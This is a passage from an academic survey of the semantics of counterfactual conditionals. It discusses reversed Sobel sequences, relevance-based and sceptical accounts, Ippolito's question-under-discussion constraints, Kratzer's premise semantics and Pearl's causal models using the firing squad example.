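| Order | Sentence | Worlds in play | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Plain | Actual, clear-view | True |
| Usual | Tall-person | Actual, clear-view, blocked | True |
| Reversed | Tall-person | Actual, clear-view, blocked | True |
| Reversed | Plain | Actual, clear-view, blocked | False |

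When the sentence about the tall person comes first, it adds a world where Sophie goes to the parade but a tall person blocks her view, and that world still counts when the next sentence is said. "If Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro" is then false, because it covers a world where she goes and misses him. Gillies sets up the worlds differently but gets the same result.

This is no longer defeatist, because the rule fixes exactly when the context changes and by how much. Von Fintel claims the strict view has a second advantage, which is that it explains why words like "any" can appear in "if" clauses ("if anyone had blocked her view"). Linguists have long thought that such words need a place where replacing a general phrase with a more specific one keeps a true sentence true. On the strict view, "if" clauses allow this replacement. Sennet and Fisher reply that "any"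 is ruled out in some places that allow the replacement and can appear in some that don't.

The more serious problem is that some reversed pairs sound fine. In an example of Moss's, John meant to propose to Mary but lost his nerve. You ask a friend of Mary's whether Mary would have accepted. The friend has promised not to tell, and says, "If John had proposed and Mary had accepted, he would have been delighted. But if he had proposed, he would have been miserable." This reply sounds fine, and it lets you infer that Mary would have refused. But on the dynamic accounts, the first sentence brings in worlds where Mary accepts, so the second should be false. To avoid this, the horizon would have to shrink again, and Gillies admitted that he had "no story at all" about when it does.

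The accounts also allow a strange inference, which Karen Lewis (2019) counts against them in *Counterfactual Skepticism*. If Sophie had gone and been shorter than she actually is, she would not have seen Pedro. Once we accept that, the horizon contains worlds where she goes and is shorter, so it should follow that if she had gone, she might have been shorter.

In another of Moss's cases, the earlier remark is a question rather than a conditional. Someone asks whether anyone remembers how Kate missed Pedro at her first parade because a tall person was in front of her, and the plain sentence about Sophie then sounds just as bad. The dynamic accounts don't explain this, because on those accounts only counterfactuals expand the horizon.

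### True, but irresponsible to say

Moss thinks that the similarity theory doesn't need to be changed, because the same clash occurs without counterfactuals. If I say "My car is around the corner", you can reply, "But cars get stolen in New York City all the time." But if you say this first, I sound rash if I then say that my car is around the corner. Your remark doesn't change where the car is, and I may well be right. But you have raised a possibility that I can't rule out, and I have spoken as if I could. Moss proposes the general principle that it is irresponsible to assert something incompatible with a salient possibility you can't rule out.

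To apply this to Sophie, we need to show that the plain sentence is incompatible with something the tall-person sentence brings to mind:

1. The tall-person sentence brings to mind the possibility that if Sophie had gone, she might have been stuck behind someone tall.
2. If that is so, some of the closest worlds where she goes are worlds where she gets stuck.
3. By the tall-person sentence, which everyone has accepted, she misses Pedro in those worlds.
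4. So she does not see Pedro in all the closest worlds where she goes, and the plain sentence is false.

Someone who cannot rule out the possibility in step 1 therefore shouldn't assert the plain sentence, even if it is true. (Step 2 uses David Lewis's definition of "might", but Moss gives another derivation for philosophers who reject that definition.) The usual order causes no trouble because people stop taking the plain sentence for granted once they hear the tall-person sentence. It would be odd to object, "But how do you know she would have missed him? We said that if she had gone, she would have seen him."

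This also explains the exceptions. Mary's friend can rule out the possibility that Mary would have accepted, and has another reason for mentioning it. Even the original reversed pair is fine if the speaker belongs to a mafia that controls the movements of every tall person at the parade. A speaker can also dismiss a possibility, as in "Oh, come on, if she'd gone, she would have seen Pedro."

Sennet and Fisher prefer this account to von Fintel's, but they point out two gaps in it. First, the tall-person sentence is only about what would happen if Sophie were stuck, so it is a little mysterious why it should suggest that she might have been. Second, we hear the clash even when we read the pair as a printed example that nobody is asserting. Perhaps we imagine a speaker, but that doesn't explain why we imagine one who doesn't know whether Sophie would have been stuck.

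Moss identifies a related case that her principle does not cover. It sounds bad to say, "Suppose that if Sophie had gone, she might have missed Pedro, but that if she had gone, she would have seen him." Someone who supposes this asserts nothing, so they can't be asserting it irresponsibly. *Presuppositional Anaphora Is The Sobel Truth* instead attributes the clash in reversed pairs to the way conditionals refer back to something earlier in the conversation, as descriptions like "the dog" do. That explanation is also compatible with a simple similarity theory.

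### Relevance as well as similarity

Karen Lewis agrees with von Fintel and Gillies that the plain sentence can go from true to false, but she explains the change by adding relevance to the similarity ordering. Irrelevance to the conversation can move a very similar world further away, and relevance can move a somewhat less similar one closer.

Suppose a friend says the plain sentence to express regret that Sophie stayed at home. The friend may properly ignore the unlikely possibility of a tall stranger standing in front of her. The world where her view is blocked is therefore further away than the world where it is clear, and the plain sentence is true. The tall-person sentence is also true, because it concerns only worlds where Sophie gets stuck. But it introduces a possibility that people in the conversation had been ignoring. If they take it seriously, the world where her view is blocked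 becomes one of the closest, and the plain sentence is now false. They can also refuse to accommodate it by insisting that tall strangers are irrelevant.

Speakers do not fully control which possibilities are relevant. In her 2019 lectures, Karen Lewis lists possibilities that nobody may ignore. If Sophie really did go to the parade, the actual world counts, whatever the speakers believe. So does any outcome that was highly probable given that she went. But worlds that differ from ours far more than the antecedent requires never count, even if somebody mentions them. Suppose I am holding a reliable, dry match. I can say that it would not have lit if it had been soaked overnight and then struck, and still truly add that it would have lit if I had struck it.

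Loewenstein (2020), in *Heim Sequences and Why Most Unqualified 'Would'-Counterfactuals are Not True*, raises two objections. When words depend on a standard, speakers can usually say which standard they had in mind. If I call a boy tall and you remind me of some basketball players, I can answer that I meant tall for his age. But after hearing the tall-person sentence, nobody says, "I meant that for our purposes she would have seen Pedro." Some people might say they meant "if nothing unexpected had happened". Suppose, though, that Sophie did go, and missed Pedro because she was stuck behind someone tall. We would say the plain sentence was false, whereas the claim about what happens if nothing unexpected occurs would not be. Karen Lewis can accept this last point, since on her account the actual world always counts if Sophie went. It is still odd that speakers can't name the standard their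 claim is supposed to depend on.

The second objection concerns the match. If it is in a room with thousands of wet matches, or only just escaped a soaking, then worlds where it is wet are quite similar to ours, so they should be able to become relevant. Yet we can still say, "If this match had been wet when I struck it, it would not have lit. Okay, but if I had struck it, it would have lit." This sounds wrong only if striking the match could itself have made it wet. It seems not to matter how similar the wet worlds are to ours, as long as the dry ones are more similar. Ordinary similarity can explain that without any appeal to relevance.

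### Was the plain sentence ever true?

If similarity explains why the match pair sounds fine, it should also explain why the Sophie pair doesn't. Loewenstein answers that the world where Sophie's view is blocked was as close to ours all along as the world where she sees clearly. Her test is that if one world is less similar to ours than another, we should be able to point to something in the actual world that makes it so. Suppose a child trips on a climbing frame and nearly falls. An onlooker says that she would have broken a bone if she had fallen, and another objects that she wouldn't have if she had been wearing a padded suit. The first can reply, "I mean that child, dressed the way she is now", because everyone can see the child's ordinary clothes. In the same way, we can point to the dryness of the match. But we can't point to anything that makes the world where Sophie's view is blocked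 less similar to ours, unless she is very tall or the spectators stood in single file.

On this view the plain sentence was never true. It seemed true because we hadn't thought of tall people. The same goes for most "would" counterfactuals, including the one about the dry match, since people sometimes strike a match at a bad angle. The true claim is that the match would probably have lit. Loewenstein explains that we leave out "probably" because it would suggest we had some special reason for doubt.

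Hájek, who wants to replace similarity with chance, reaches the same conclusion from a strict truth condition. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true just in case

ch<sub>t</sub>(C | A) = 1,

where the left-hand side is the chance of C given A at a time *t* shortly, but not too shortly, before the time of A. Suppose that before the parade there was a 95 per cent chance of Sophie's seeing Pedro if she went. The plain sentence is then false, and "She would probably have seen Pedro" is true. Hájek thinks that we get by with such falsehoods because they are close enough to the truth, as when we say that France is hexagonal.

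He also argues that "most similar" was the wrong standard, because the most similar way for something to happen may be an improbable one. Suppose you reach an appointment a minute early after a long journey. Would you have been on time if you had got lost? Getting lost very briefly differs least from what happened, so the similarity theory suggests that you would. But if your most likely mistake was missing a turning, which would have delayed you for a long time, that answer seems wrong.

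That example relies on an everyday notion of similarity, which David Lewis had given up by 1979. Another example challenges the list of criteria he replaced it with, which gives great weight to an exact match with actual history. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year. On Lewis's list, if he had, he would have done so at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, because the later the click, the longer the exact match. The same holds for everyone else who didn't click their fingers last year, so they would all have clicked at the same moment.

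Lewis later added that remarkable coincidences make a world less similar to ours. Hájek replies that this would make the gambler's fallacy true. If twenty heads in a row would be a remarkable coincidence and nineteen would not, then a coin that landed heads nineteen times would not land heads on the next toss.

These cases are a serious problem for any theory on which only the most similar worlds matter. They are less of a problem for Karen Lewis's theory, because relevance can bring in clicks at other times of the year. She answers sceptics that a small chance of failure makes a "would" claim false only when someone raises it and the others accept it as relevant. In the kitchen, it is true that my coffee mug would have fallen to the floor if I had dropped it, even if we would have to allow in a discussion of quantum physics that it might have tunnelled to China.

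Karen Lewis's answer has a drawback, which appears in the case of a million-ticket lottery that was never drawn. If we may ignore one-in-a-million chances, we can truly say of each ticket that it would not have won. Joining these claims gives the false result that no ticket would have won. She accepts that we cannot always join consequents in this way, but adds that asserting even a few of those sentences would make the small chances relevant, and the sentences would stop being true.

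Scepticism alone does not explain the effect of order either. Sennet and Fisher note that Hájek counts both sentences about Sophie as false in either order. If they are false in both orders, their falsity can't explain why one order sounds better. Sceptics also have to appeal to which possibilities people have noticed, as Loewenstein does.

Moss (2023), in *A synthesis view of counterfactuals*, argues that strict accounts, among which she includes Hájek's, also fail to fit our judgements of probability. If the plain sentence covers the blocked world as well as the clear-view world, it is certainly false, and we should give it no credence. Yet someone who knows that few people had their view blocked may think it very likely that Sophie would have seen Pedro. In her newer account, Moss adopts an insight about antecedents from the similarity theories. Any account that makes the plain sentence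 probable still has to explain why it sounds wrong after the tall-person sentence. Her earlier principle could help, because we can think something very likely without being able to rule out the alternative.

### "So would she have seen him?"

Suppose someone says that Sophie might have missed Pedro if she had gone, and then asks, "So would she have seen him?" If the remark makes the blocked world relevant, as it does on the dynamic accounts and Karen Lewis's, the answer should be "No". On Hájek's account, the answer should be "No" both before and after the remark. But as Moss observes, "No" sounds wrong here and "I don't know for sure" sounds right. We can even add, "I suspect that she would have." "No" is fine if the question is whether Sophie would definitely have seen him. Von Fintel suggests that a counterfactual is neither true nor false when its consequent is true in some of the worlds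 it covers and false in others. That could explain the reluctance to say "No", but not the suspicion that she would have seen him.

This favours the view that mentioning a tall spectator usually changes what we can confidently say about Sophie without changing the question. If an actual fact rules out the possibility a remark raises, as the match being dry does, the answerer can acknowledge the remark and still give the same answer.

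Sometimes the question does change, because the asker wants the possibility to count. A friend who wonders whether Sophie missed a treat is not asking about tall strangers, so "No, someone might have been in the way" would be pedantic. An organiser deciding whether to build a raised platform may use the same words but want to hear about blocked views, so "Yes, she would have seen him" would be a bad answer. In *Context-Indexed Counterfactuals*, Popieluch proposes labelling each counterfactual with its context, which would make these visibly different questions, but ordinary speech has no such labels.

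Someone who can't tell which of the two is asking could answer, "She would probably have seen him, unless she had got stuck behind someone tall." Loewenstein's point about "probably" matters less here because the asker has already heard the reason for doubt.

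## A coin toss and a bet: how the question being discussed selects the facts

Two people who ask whether Sophie would have seen Pedro may want to consider different possibilities. What people want to find out can also affect which actual facts they hold fixed, as two examples with the same coin show.

Peter presses a button on a device that tosses a coin at random, and the coin comes up heads. The statement "If Susan had pressed the button, the coin would have come up heads" seems false, because it might just as well have come up tails.

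Now suppose Peter and Susan take turns pressing the button. Both bet on every toss, but only the one who presses pays $10 for a wrong bet. On Peter's turn, he bets on heads, Susan bets on tails, and the coin comes up heads. Someone says, "Susan, you're lucky! If *you* had pressed the button, you would have lost $10." This seems true.

Ippolito (2016), in *How similar is similar enough?*, compares these examples because we treat the same fact differently in each. Susan would have lost her money only if the coin had still come up heads, so we must be holding heads fixed in the second example, but not in the first. If we held it fixed in both, we would have to say that the random device was bound to give Susan heads, and if we held it fixed in neither, that she might equally well have won her bet.

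Kment's rule that a shared fact counts only if it has the same causes explained the lottery examples, but it doesn't distinguish these two. If Susan had pressed the button, her press would have caused the toss, so the rule excludes heads in both examples, which is right only in the first.

### A hat and a castle

The philosopher Pavel Tichý described a similar problem in 1976. Jones always wears his hat in bad weather and leaves it to chance in fine weather. Today the weather is bad, so he is wearing his hat. We can't say that he would be wearing it if the weather were fine. But a fine-weather world where he happens to wear his hat seems more like ours than one where he doesn't, and as Stalnaker observed, we could choose that world without giving up any other similarity to ours.

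Lewis's ranked list gives the right answer here, because it gives little or no weight to similarities that arise after a world diverges from ours. But the linguist Frank Veltman changed the story in 2005. In his version, Jones tosses a coin every morning before he checks the weather, and in fine weather he wears his hat if the coin comes up heads. Today the coin came up heads, the weather is bad and Jones is wearing his hat. It seems true that he would be wearing it if the weather had been fine. In judging this, we hold fixed that the coin came up heads, but still not that Jones is wearing his hat. Ippolito argues that Lewis's list can't explain this, since the fine-weather worlds diverge from ours before the toss, and the coin could then land either way. A defender could reply that the sky might have cleared after the toss, but we would presumably give the same answer if we were asked to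 suppose it had been clear since dawn.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave an example in which even the wording matters. King Ludwig of Bavaria is always at Leoni Castle when the flag is up and the lights are both on. Right now the lights are on, the flag is down and the king is away. Most of us would accept that if the flag were up, the king would be in the castle, but not that the lights would be off, although that would fit the rule just as well.

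Suppose somebody had instead told us that whenever the king is away, the flag is down or the lights are out. This is logically equivalent to the original rule, because both exclude only the case where the flag is up, the lights are on and the king is away. The lights, the flag and the king are also as they were, but Kratzer noticed that our judgments change. We are no longer sure that the king would be in the castle, and "the lights would be off" no longer seems clearly wrong.

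These judgments come from linguists and the people they consulted, and Ippolito gives no numbers. If the judgments are right, a theory based only on the facts and their logical relations can't be complete.

### Premises that belong together

Kratzer's theory is a form of premise semantics, which builds on Goodman's idea of adding suitable true premises to the antecedent.

We start with a stock of true premises about the world and consider every consistent set that contains the antecedent and some of those premises. "If A, would C" is true if we can enlarge each of these sets into a consistent set that implies C by adding more premises from the stock. In the castle example, we begin with the flag being up and the rule about the king. If we add that the lights are on, it follows that the king is in the castle. If we instead add that he is away, it follows that the lights are off. We can't add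 both, so without a further restriction neither counterfactual is true.

Kratzer (1989), in *An Investigation of the Lumps of Thought*, looked for the restriction in a relation she called "lumping". Suppose Paula says that the only thing she did yesterday evening was paint a still life, and someone objects that she also painted the apples and bananas in it. The objection is silly because painting the fruit was part of painting the still life. One true proposition lumps another if every part of the actual world that makes the first true also makes the second true. Kratzer required every set of premises to include whatever its members lump and whatever follows logically from them.

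In Ippolito's summary, this rules out holding fixed the king's absence. The rule and the king's absence together imply that the flag is down or the lights are off. Since the lights are actually on, that "or" statement is true only because the flag is down, so it lumps the fact that the flag is down. That fact contradicts the supposition that the flag is up.

But the same argument seems to rule out the other set. The rule and the lights being on imply that either the flag is down or the king is in the castle. Since the king is actually away, this is also true only because the flag is down. So the requirement, as summarised, doesn't explain why we prefer to keep the lights on or why the wording of the rule makes a difference.

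In a version published in 2012, Kratzer added a preference for confirming propositions. Roughly, a confirming proposition describes a positive instance of a regularity; strictly, it lumps the regularity in every world where both are true. "The lights are on, the flag is up and the king is in the castle" confirms the original rule, while "The king is away and the lights are out" confirms the reworded one. When we choose premises, we favour sets that imply an instance of whichever rule we have in mind.

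Kratzer supported this with an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He showed students cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which they would have to turn over to check the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most chose the vowels and the even numbers. They should have chosen the vowels and the odd numbers, because an odd number with a vowel on its back would refute the claim. Kratzer took this to show that people are biased towards positive instances.

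The preference explains Tichý's hat example. "The weather is bad and Jones is wearing his hat" confirms the rule about Jones, so it is included as a single premise, and Kratzer doesn't allow its parts to be listed again separately. When we suppose that the weather is fine, we have to drop the whole premise, including the claim that Jones is wearing his hat.

It also explains why rewording the rule about the king matters, but it predicts too large a change. With the reworded rule, "If the flag were up, the lights would be off" should be true, but people are only unsure whether it is. Kratzer suggested that the reworded rule describes the regularity less naturally.

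Ippolito objects that verdicts can differ even when the same regularities apply. Suppose you, Peter and Susan are on a team. You like Susan, but you are mean to Peter whenever you get the chance. The team bets on tails, Peter presses the button, the coin comes up heads, and you shout at him. The sentence "If Susan had pressed the button, you would not have said a bad word to her" seems true, but "If Susan had pressed the button, the coin would have come up heads" seems false. Ippolito concludes that we hold the heads outcome fixed when judging the first sentence but not the second.

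This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first sentence is true whether or not we hold fixed that the coin came up heads. If Susan had pressed the button and the coin had come up tails, the team would have won, and you would have had no reason to shout at anyone. The example with Susan's $10 is better evidence because the answer there depends on the coin.

### Dropping whatever already answers the question

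Ippolito's own explanation starts from an idea of the linguist Craige Roberts. At any moment, the people in a conversation are trying to answer some question, often one that nobody has asked aloud. This is the question under discussion, and a remark is relevant if it helps to answer it. Ippolito treats a counterfactual as an answer to a conditional question. For example, "If Susan had pressed the button, the coin would have come up heads" answers the question "If Susan had pressed the button, how would the coin have come up?"

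It would be pointless to ask that question while holding fixed that the coin came up heads, because the answer would be settled in advance. The two constraints are meant to prevent this. We begin with the truths that describe the actual world and remove some of them:

- Consistency removes any fact that contradicts the antecedent, and any fact that follows from the antecedent's being false.
- Non-Triviality removes any fact that by itself implies a possible answer to the question, and any fact that follows from such an answer.

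We then take the worlds where the antecedent is true and keep those that best fit the remaining facts. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all of them.

The second half of each constraint matters. Suppose that an author must have published at least two books to be nominated for a prize, and that Mary has published three and been nominated. It seems false that she would still have been nominated if she hadn't published three. But if we removed only the fact that she published three, the fact that she published two would remain, and she would still qualify. Similarly, if we removed the fact that Jones is wearing his hat but kept the fact that he is wearing something, we would have to conclude that he would be wearing something in fine weather simply because he is wearing a hat now.

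The table applies the constraints to the examples so far.

| Counterfactual | Removed by Consistency | Removed by Non-Triviality | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine weather, so Jones wears his hat (Tichý) | The weather is bad | Jones is wearing his hat | In bad weather he always wears it | False |
| Fine weather, so Jones wears his hat (Veltman) | The weather is bad | Jones is wearing his hat | The coin came up heads; after heads he wears it in fine weather | True |
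| Susan presses, so the coin comes up heads | Peter pressed the button | The coin came up heads | The device is random | False |
| Susan presses, so she loses $10 | Peter pressed the button | Susan did not lose $10 | The coin came up heads; she bet on tails; whoever presses pays for a wrong bet | True |
| The flag is up, so the king is in the castle | The flag is down | The king is away | The lights are on; the rule about the king | True |

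In the fourth row, we can hold fixed the fact that the coin landed heads because it doesn't by itself imply that Susan would have lost. That follows only when we add her bet and the rules of the game. Ippolito allows facts to imply the answer in combination, since otherwise no counterfactual could be informative.

### Finding the question

The constraints must be applied to a question, and that question can't be arbitrary. If any question were allowed, "If the flag were up, the lights would be off" would count as true. The question would be about the lights, so Non-Triviality would remove the fact that they are on, while the fact that the king is away would stay fixed.

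Ippolito blocks this by linking questions to regularities. When someone says that Jones always wears his hat in bad weather, they partly answer the larger question of when Jones wears his hat. That question divides into smaller ones about bad weather and fine weather, forming a tree with the larger question as its root. If a regularity has two conditions, as in "whenever the lights are on and the flag is up", the tree needs two levels below the root, one for each condition. A counterfactual is relevant only if the question it answers appears below the root of some tree that the conversation, or what people know about the world, has brought to mind.

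The original rule about King Ludwig gives a tree about when the king is in the castle. "Would he be there if the flag were up?" belongs to that tree, but "Would the lights be off if the flag were up?" does not, so the sentence about the lights is strange in that context, not merely false. The reworded rule gives a tree about when the lights are out or the flag is down, divided according to whether the king is away. Neither question belongs to that tree. This explains why people become unsure about both sentences, without requiring Ippolito to claim that one rule is more natural than the other.

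The sentence about the lights becomes acceptable if we change the facts. Suppose the king has stopped visiting, and a caretaker plays with the flag and the lights but never has the flag up and the lights on at the same time. Ippolito thinks we would then say that if the flag were up, the lights would be off. The lights are at issue in this case, and the king's whereabouts no longer are.

For Susan's $10, the regularity is that you lose if your bet is wrong and you pressed the button. Its tree includes questions about who presses, so we can ask what would have happened if Susan had. But a slight change to the game raises a problem for the method in the table. Suppose that who presses makes no difference to my bet. I bet on tails, Peter pressed, the coin came up heads and I lost $10. "If Susan had pressed the button, I would have lost $10" seems false, but neither constraint removes heads,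 so by this method it should be true.

Ippolito answers that who presses the button is not part of this regularity, so the question of who presses appears nowhere below the root. To make the sentence relevant, we silently add every combination of bet and outcome to its antecedent, and I win in some of these. This gives the right verdict, but the step seems designed to fit the example. It also lets my bet vary, although Susan's pressing the button gives no reason to think I would have bet differently.

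In the game where only the presser pays, the account also makes "If Susan had pressed, she would have lost $10" true and "If Susan had pressed, the coin would have come up heads" false, even though she could have lost only if the coin had come up heads. Ippolito can say that the question changes between the two sentences, and so do the facts we keep. But a listener who has just accepted the first sentence would probably find it strange to deny the second.

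A more technical problem resembles Goodman's difficulty about which truths can be combined with the antecedent. In Tichý's story, it happens to be true today that the weather is bad if and only if Jones is wearing his hat. This fact satisfies both constraints, but if we hold it fixed, it follows that Jones would not be wearing his hat if the weather were fine, although he is supposed to leave that to chance. We need a way to exclude artificial facts like this from the original list. Kratzer's requirement that premises be "cognitively viable", roughly the kind of thing people can naturally think, might do this.

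### Starting from relevance

Ippolito keeps the similarity ordering and uses the question to adjust it. Nichols (2020), in *Relevance first*, thinks similarity should not play the main role. On this view, a counterfactual is true if and only if every contextually relevant way of making its antecedent true also makes its consequent true. Sometimes only the closest ways are relevant, but often we care about a wider range.

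An example from Hájek shows the appeal of this. Nearly everyone he asked said that "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false, because Baghdad isn't in Italy. But if we are more likely to visit Rome, and Rome is easier to get to, the closest worlds may all be ones where we are in Rome. The similarity theory would then make the sentence true. Nichols can say that the antecedent mentions two ways it could be true and that both are relevant.

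Both heads and tails are relevant when we ask how the coin would have come up for Susan, but only heads is relevant when we tell her that she would have lost $10. Nichols's definition gives the right verdicts once we specify which outcomes are relevant. It doesn't explain why tails stopped being relevant, though Ippolito's account at least offers a reason.

Hájek would question the verdict instead. He argues that we may never ignore an outcome that had a chance of one half. He also distinguishes a toss that took place from one that didn't, since we can film the first and see how it landed, but it is mysterious how there could be a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Peter's toss took place, while Susan's is only imagined. If we apply Hájek's principle strictly, Susan would have had an even chance of losing, and the remark about her luck is false. Perhaps the speaker means that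 she would have lost on a toss that came up heads, as this one did. That is a reasonable paraphrase, but we still need to know how Susan recognises this meaning.

In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Connective-Contextualism*, Tang (2026) uses the question under discussion to explain what Karen Lewis means by relevance. A possibility is relevant if it at least partly answers the question, or if it supports or counts against an answer being considered. A logically possible answer that people had ignored can also become relevant if they agree to consider it. A principle of cognitive economy limits which answers people consider. Unless something prompts them to do otherwise, they reason with the simplest causal picture, which for everyday objects means ordinary physics rather than quantum mechanics.

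Suppose we ask whether a cup would break if you let go of it. The possible answers are that it would and that it wouldn't. The cup would survive only if there were a quantum accident or something like a thick carpet, and nobody has mentioned either. Tang therefore removes the second answer, which makes "It would break" true. If people start to take such an accident seriously, the second answer is possible again and the claim becomes false, as on Karen Lewis's account.

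Loewenstein objects that speakers can't name the standard behind a counterfactual as they can with "tall". Tang replies that context-dependent expressions may share only a family resemblance, and that people may need longer to agree on what is relevant than on how tall counts as tall. Tang also addresses the worry that counterfactuals would no longer be objective, arguing that the regularities of a field of research determine what is relevant within it.

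Tang's way of combining relevance with similarity has a problem. For each answer still being considered, we choose the closest worlds where the antecedent is true and that answer holds. The counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all the chosen worlds. But if "It wouldn't break" is still being considered, the cup survives in some of those worlds, so "It would break" is false. Taken literally, then, a "would" claim can be true only after every competing answer has been removed, which settles the question before anyone replies. In the example of Susan's $10, the verdict depends on removing the answer that she would not have lost, and cognitive economy gives us no reason to remove it, since heads and tails are equally simple. Tang says that the definition gives only some core elements of relevance, but a fuller list of relevant possibilities would not by itself fix this problem.

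### Can the hearer tell beforehand?

In simple cases, Ippolito's account can predict our verdicts on counterfactuals, because it lets us identify the question being discussed before we decide whether the sentence is true. A theory that identified the question only afterwards would describe our verdicts without predicting them. When a conversation suggests several questions, she says, the counterfactual's consequent shows which one it is meant to answer. A question such as "If Susan had pressed the button, would she have lost $10?" also contains the consequent, so before answering, the hearer can infer that they must drop the fact that Susan kept her $10 and can hold fixed the fact that the coin came up heads.

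It is less clear how the hearer knows which regularities matter. In the betting examples, we can state the rules of the game first and use them to predict the verdict. In ordinary conversation, many regularities are common knowledge, and Ippolito doesn't say how to rank them. Her rules contain no probabilities, so a hearer can't use them to work out which reading is more likely.

The consequent can also be misleading. Ippolito discusses the sentence "If the dam had broken, the water would have been low". It could mean that the water would have run out through the break. But suppose the dam held, and you are worrying about what a flood would have done to the fields. I might say the same sentence to reassure you that the water was low anyway, so the damage would have been modest. On the first reading, we don't hold the actual water level fixed, because the question is about that level. On the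 second, we do, because the question is about damage and the water level is a reason for the answer. A hearer who looked only at the consequent would miss the second reading, which is clear from what you had just been worrying about.

The older examples show a more basic limit of Ippolito's two constraints. One example is "If Caesar had been in command in Korea, would he have used the atom bomb?" We can hold fixed either Caesar's ignorance of modern weapons or the real commander's knowledge of the bomb, but not both. The constraints exclude neither fact, because neither on its own contradicts the antecedent or implies an answer. The same goes for Jim's pride and yesterday's quarrel. We therefore still need Lewis's default or a cue from the speaker to decide which fact to give up.

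The constraints therefore only rule out treating the thing being asked about as already settled. This explains the hat and coin examples, but it doesn't determine the reading when two facts conflict and both are only reasons for an answer.

### Questions with no consequent

The hearer has even less to work with when someone simply asks, "What if Susan had pressed the button?" There is no consequent to show which fact is in question. Bledin and Rawlins (2019), in *What Ifs*, study how people understand such questions. They distinguish four main uses:

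- starting a new line of speculation, as in "What if Napoleon had won at Waterloo?";
- asking for more detail, as when someone hears about a train and asks, "What if the train is full?";
- challenging what someone has said;
- suggesting an answer or a plan.

The challenging use is the easiest to analyse. Someone asks whether you are coming to the party, and you say no. They reply, "What if Joanna is there?" They are asking the original question again, this time supposing that Joanna will be there. Bledin and Rawlins propose that "what if" always works this way. The hearer adopts the supposition and considers the current question under it, and at least two answers must still be open. If there is no suitable question, the hearer must supply one, which is a form of accommodation.

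Suppose two colleagues are deciding whom to invite to give a talk, and one asks, "What if we invite Professor Plum?" The last two talks were about phonology, the study of sound systems in language, and the colleagues want Plum only for a talk about meaning. The hearer can then work out that the question is which kind of talk Plum would give. It would be silly to hear it as asking whom they would invite, since it already supposes that they invite Plum. Bledin and Rawlins represent the colleagues' aims as a decision problem, which lists the available actions, the circumstances outside their control and how much they would like each outcome. The question that the hearer supplies should help to solve that problem.

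Without other clues, a hearer could in principle take "what if" to ask what the world would be like in every respect. Bledin and Rawlins doubt that people ever interpret it that broadly. They think hearers narrow the question by considering what people are attending to, what the hearer could be expected to know, and what the asker seems to want. They also note that "what if" calls for an answer in a way that a bare supposition does not. If someone says, "Suppose Napoleon had won at Waterloo," and waits for a reply, you may well ask where they are going with this.

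Their formal model covers only suppositions that might be true, and they say counterfactual ones would need further machinery, such as a similarity ordering. But we can combine their idea with Ippolito's. After the game, a friend asks, "What if Susan had pressed the button?" If the friend is working out who was lucky not to pay, the question to supply is whether Susan would have lost $10. We hold the heads result fixed and answer that she would have. If the friend suspects that Peter has a trick for getting heads, the question to supply is how the coin would have landed for somebody else. We no longer hold the result fixed, and we answer that the coin could have landed either way. Someone who doesn't know what the friend suspects might answer "She'd have lost $10", which wouldn't help the friend find out whether Peter cheated.

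## The firing squad: what experiments show about the reading people choose

The verdicts on Jim, Sophie and Susan come mostly from philosophers and linguists, who consulted their own intuitions and sometimes those of a few other people. Psychologists have asked hundreds of people the same kind of question, often using a scenario from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

An officer commands a firing squad of two marksmen, B and C. Both always obey orders and never miss, and one bullet is enough to kill. The officer gives the order, both marksmen shoot, and the prisoner dies. If B had not shot, would the prisoner still have died? Would the officer still have given the order?

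To suppose that B did not shoot, we have to give up either the order or B's obedience, much as we had to give up either Jim's quarrel or his pride. If we hold the order fixed, B disobeys, C shoots anyway and the prisoner dies. If we hold the marksmen's obedience fixed, there was no order, so C doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives.

The better reading depends on why someone is asking. A court that wants to know whether B's bullet made the difference should hold the order fixed. If a witness backtracks and answers that the prisoner would have lived, the court may wrongly conclude that B's bullet made the difference. But suppose a guard who could see only B's rifle is explaining how he knew the prisoner was dead. He can say that the prisoner would have been alive if B had not shot, because B holds his fire only when there is no order. A listener who held the order fixed would think the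 guard was wrong.

### Equations that work in one direction

Pearl represents such a situation with a structural causal model. The model has a variable for each event and an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. If we write 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, the firing squad looks like this:

- A = 1 (the officer gives the order, for reasons outside the model)
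- B = A (marksman B shoots if the officer gives the order, and not otherwise)
- C = A (the same for marksman C)
- D = max(B, C) (the prisoner dies if at least one marksman shoots)

We can't rewrite B = A as A = B, as we could in algebra, because the order causes the shot, not the other way round. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2012), in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, explain the difference with Pearl's example of a sprinkler. You can infer something about the weather from finding the sprinkler on, but not from turning it on yourself.

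Turning the sprinkler on is an intervention: it sets a variable to a value by outside action and leaves the variable's causes untouched. To intervene on a variable in the model, we delete its equation and write in the new value. Pearl treats a counterfactual as a question about an imagined intervention. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, describe his method in three steps:

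1. Use what actually happened to find the value of every variable. Here all four are 1.
2. Replace B = A with B = 0, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Work out the remaining values. A is still 1, so C is 1, and D = max(0, 1) = 1.

The officer would still have given the order, and the prisoner would still have died. This answer agrees with Lewis's standard resolution, and deleting the equation serves the same purpose as his small violation of law. Unlike Lewis, Pearl takes causes as given.

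In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed an account that holds the causal laws fixed instead. We consider only situations that obey all the laws, and among those, the ones that differ least from what happened. The laws of the firing squad allow two situations, one where all four events happen and one where none does, and B holds his fire only in the second.

| If marksman B had not shot… | Pearl | Hiddleston |
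|---|---|---|
| would the officer have given the order? | Yes | No |
| would marksman C have shot? | Yes | No |
| would the prisoner have died? | Yes | No |

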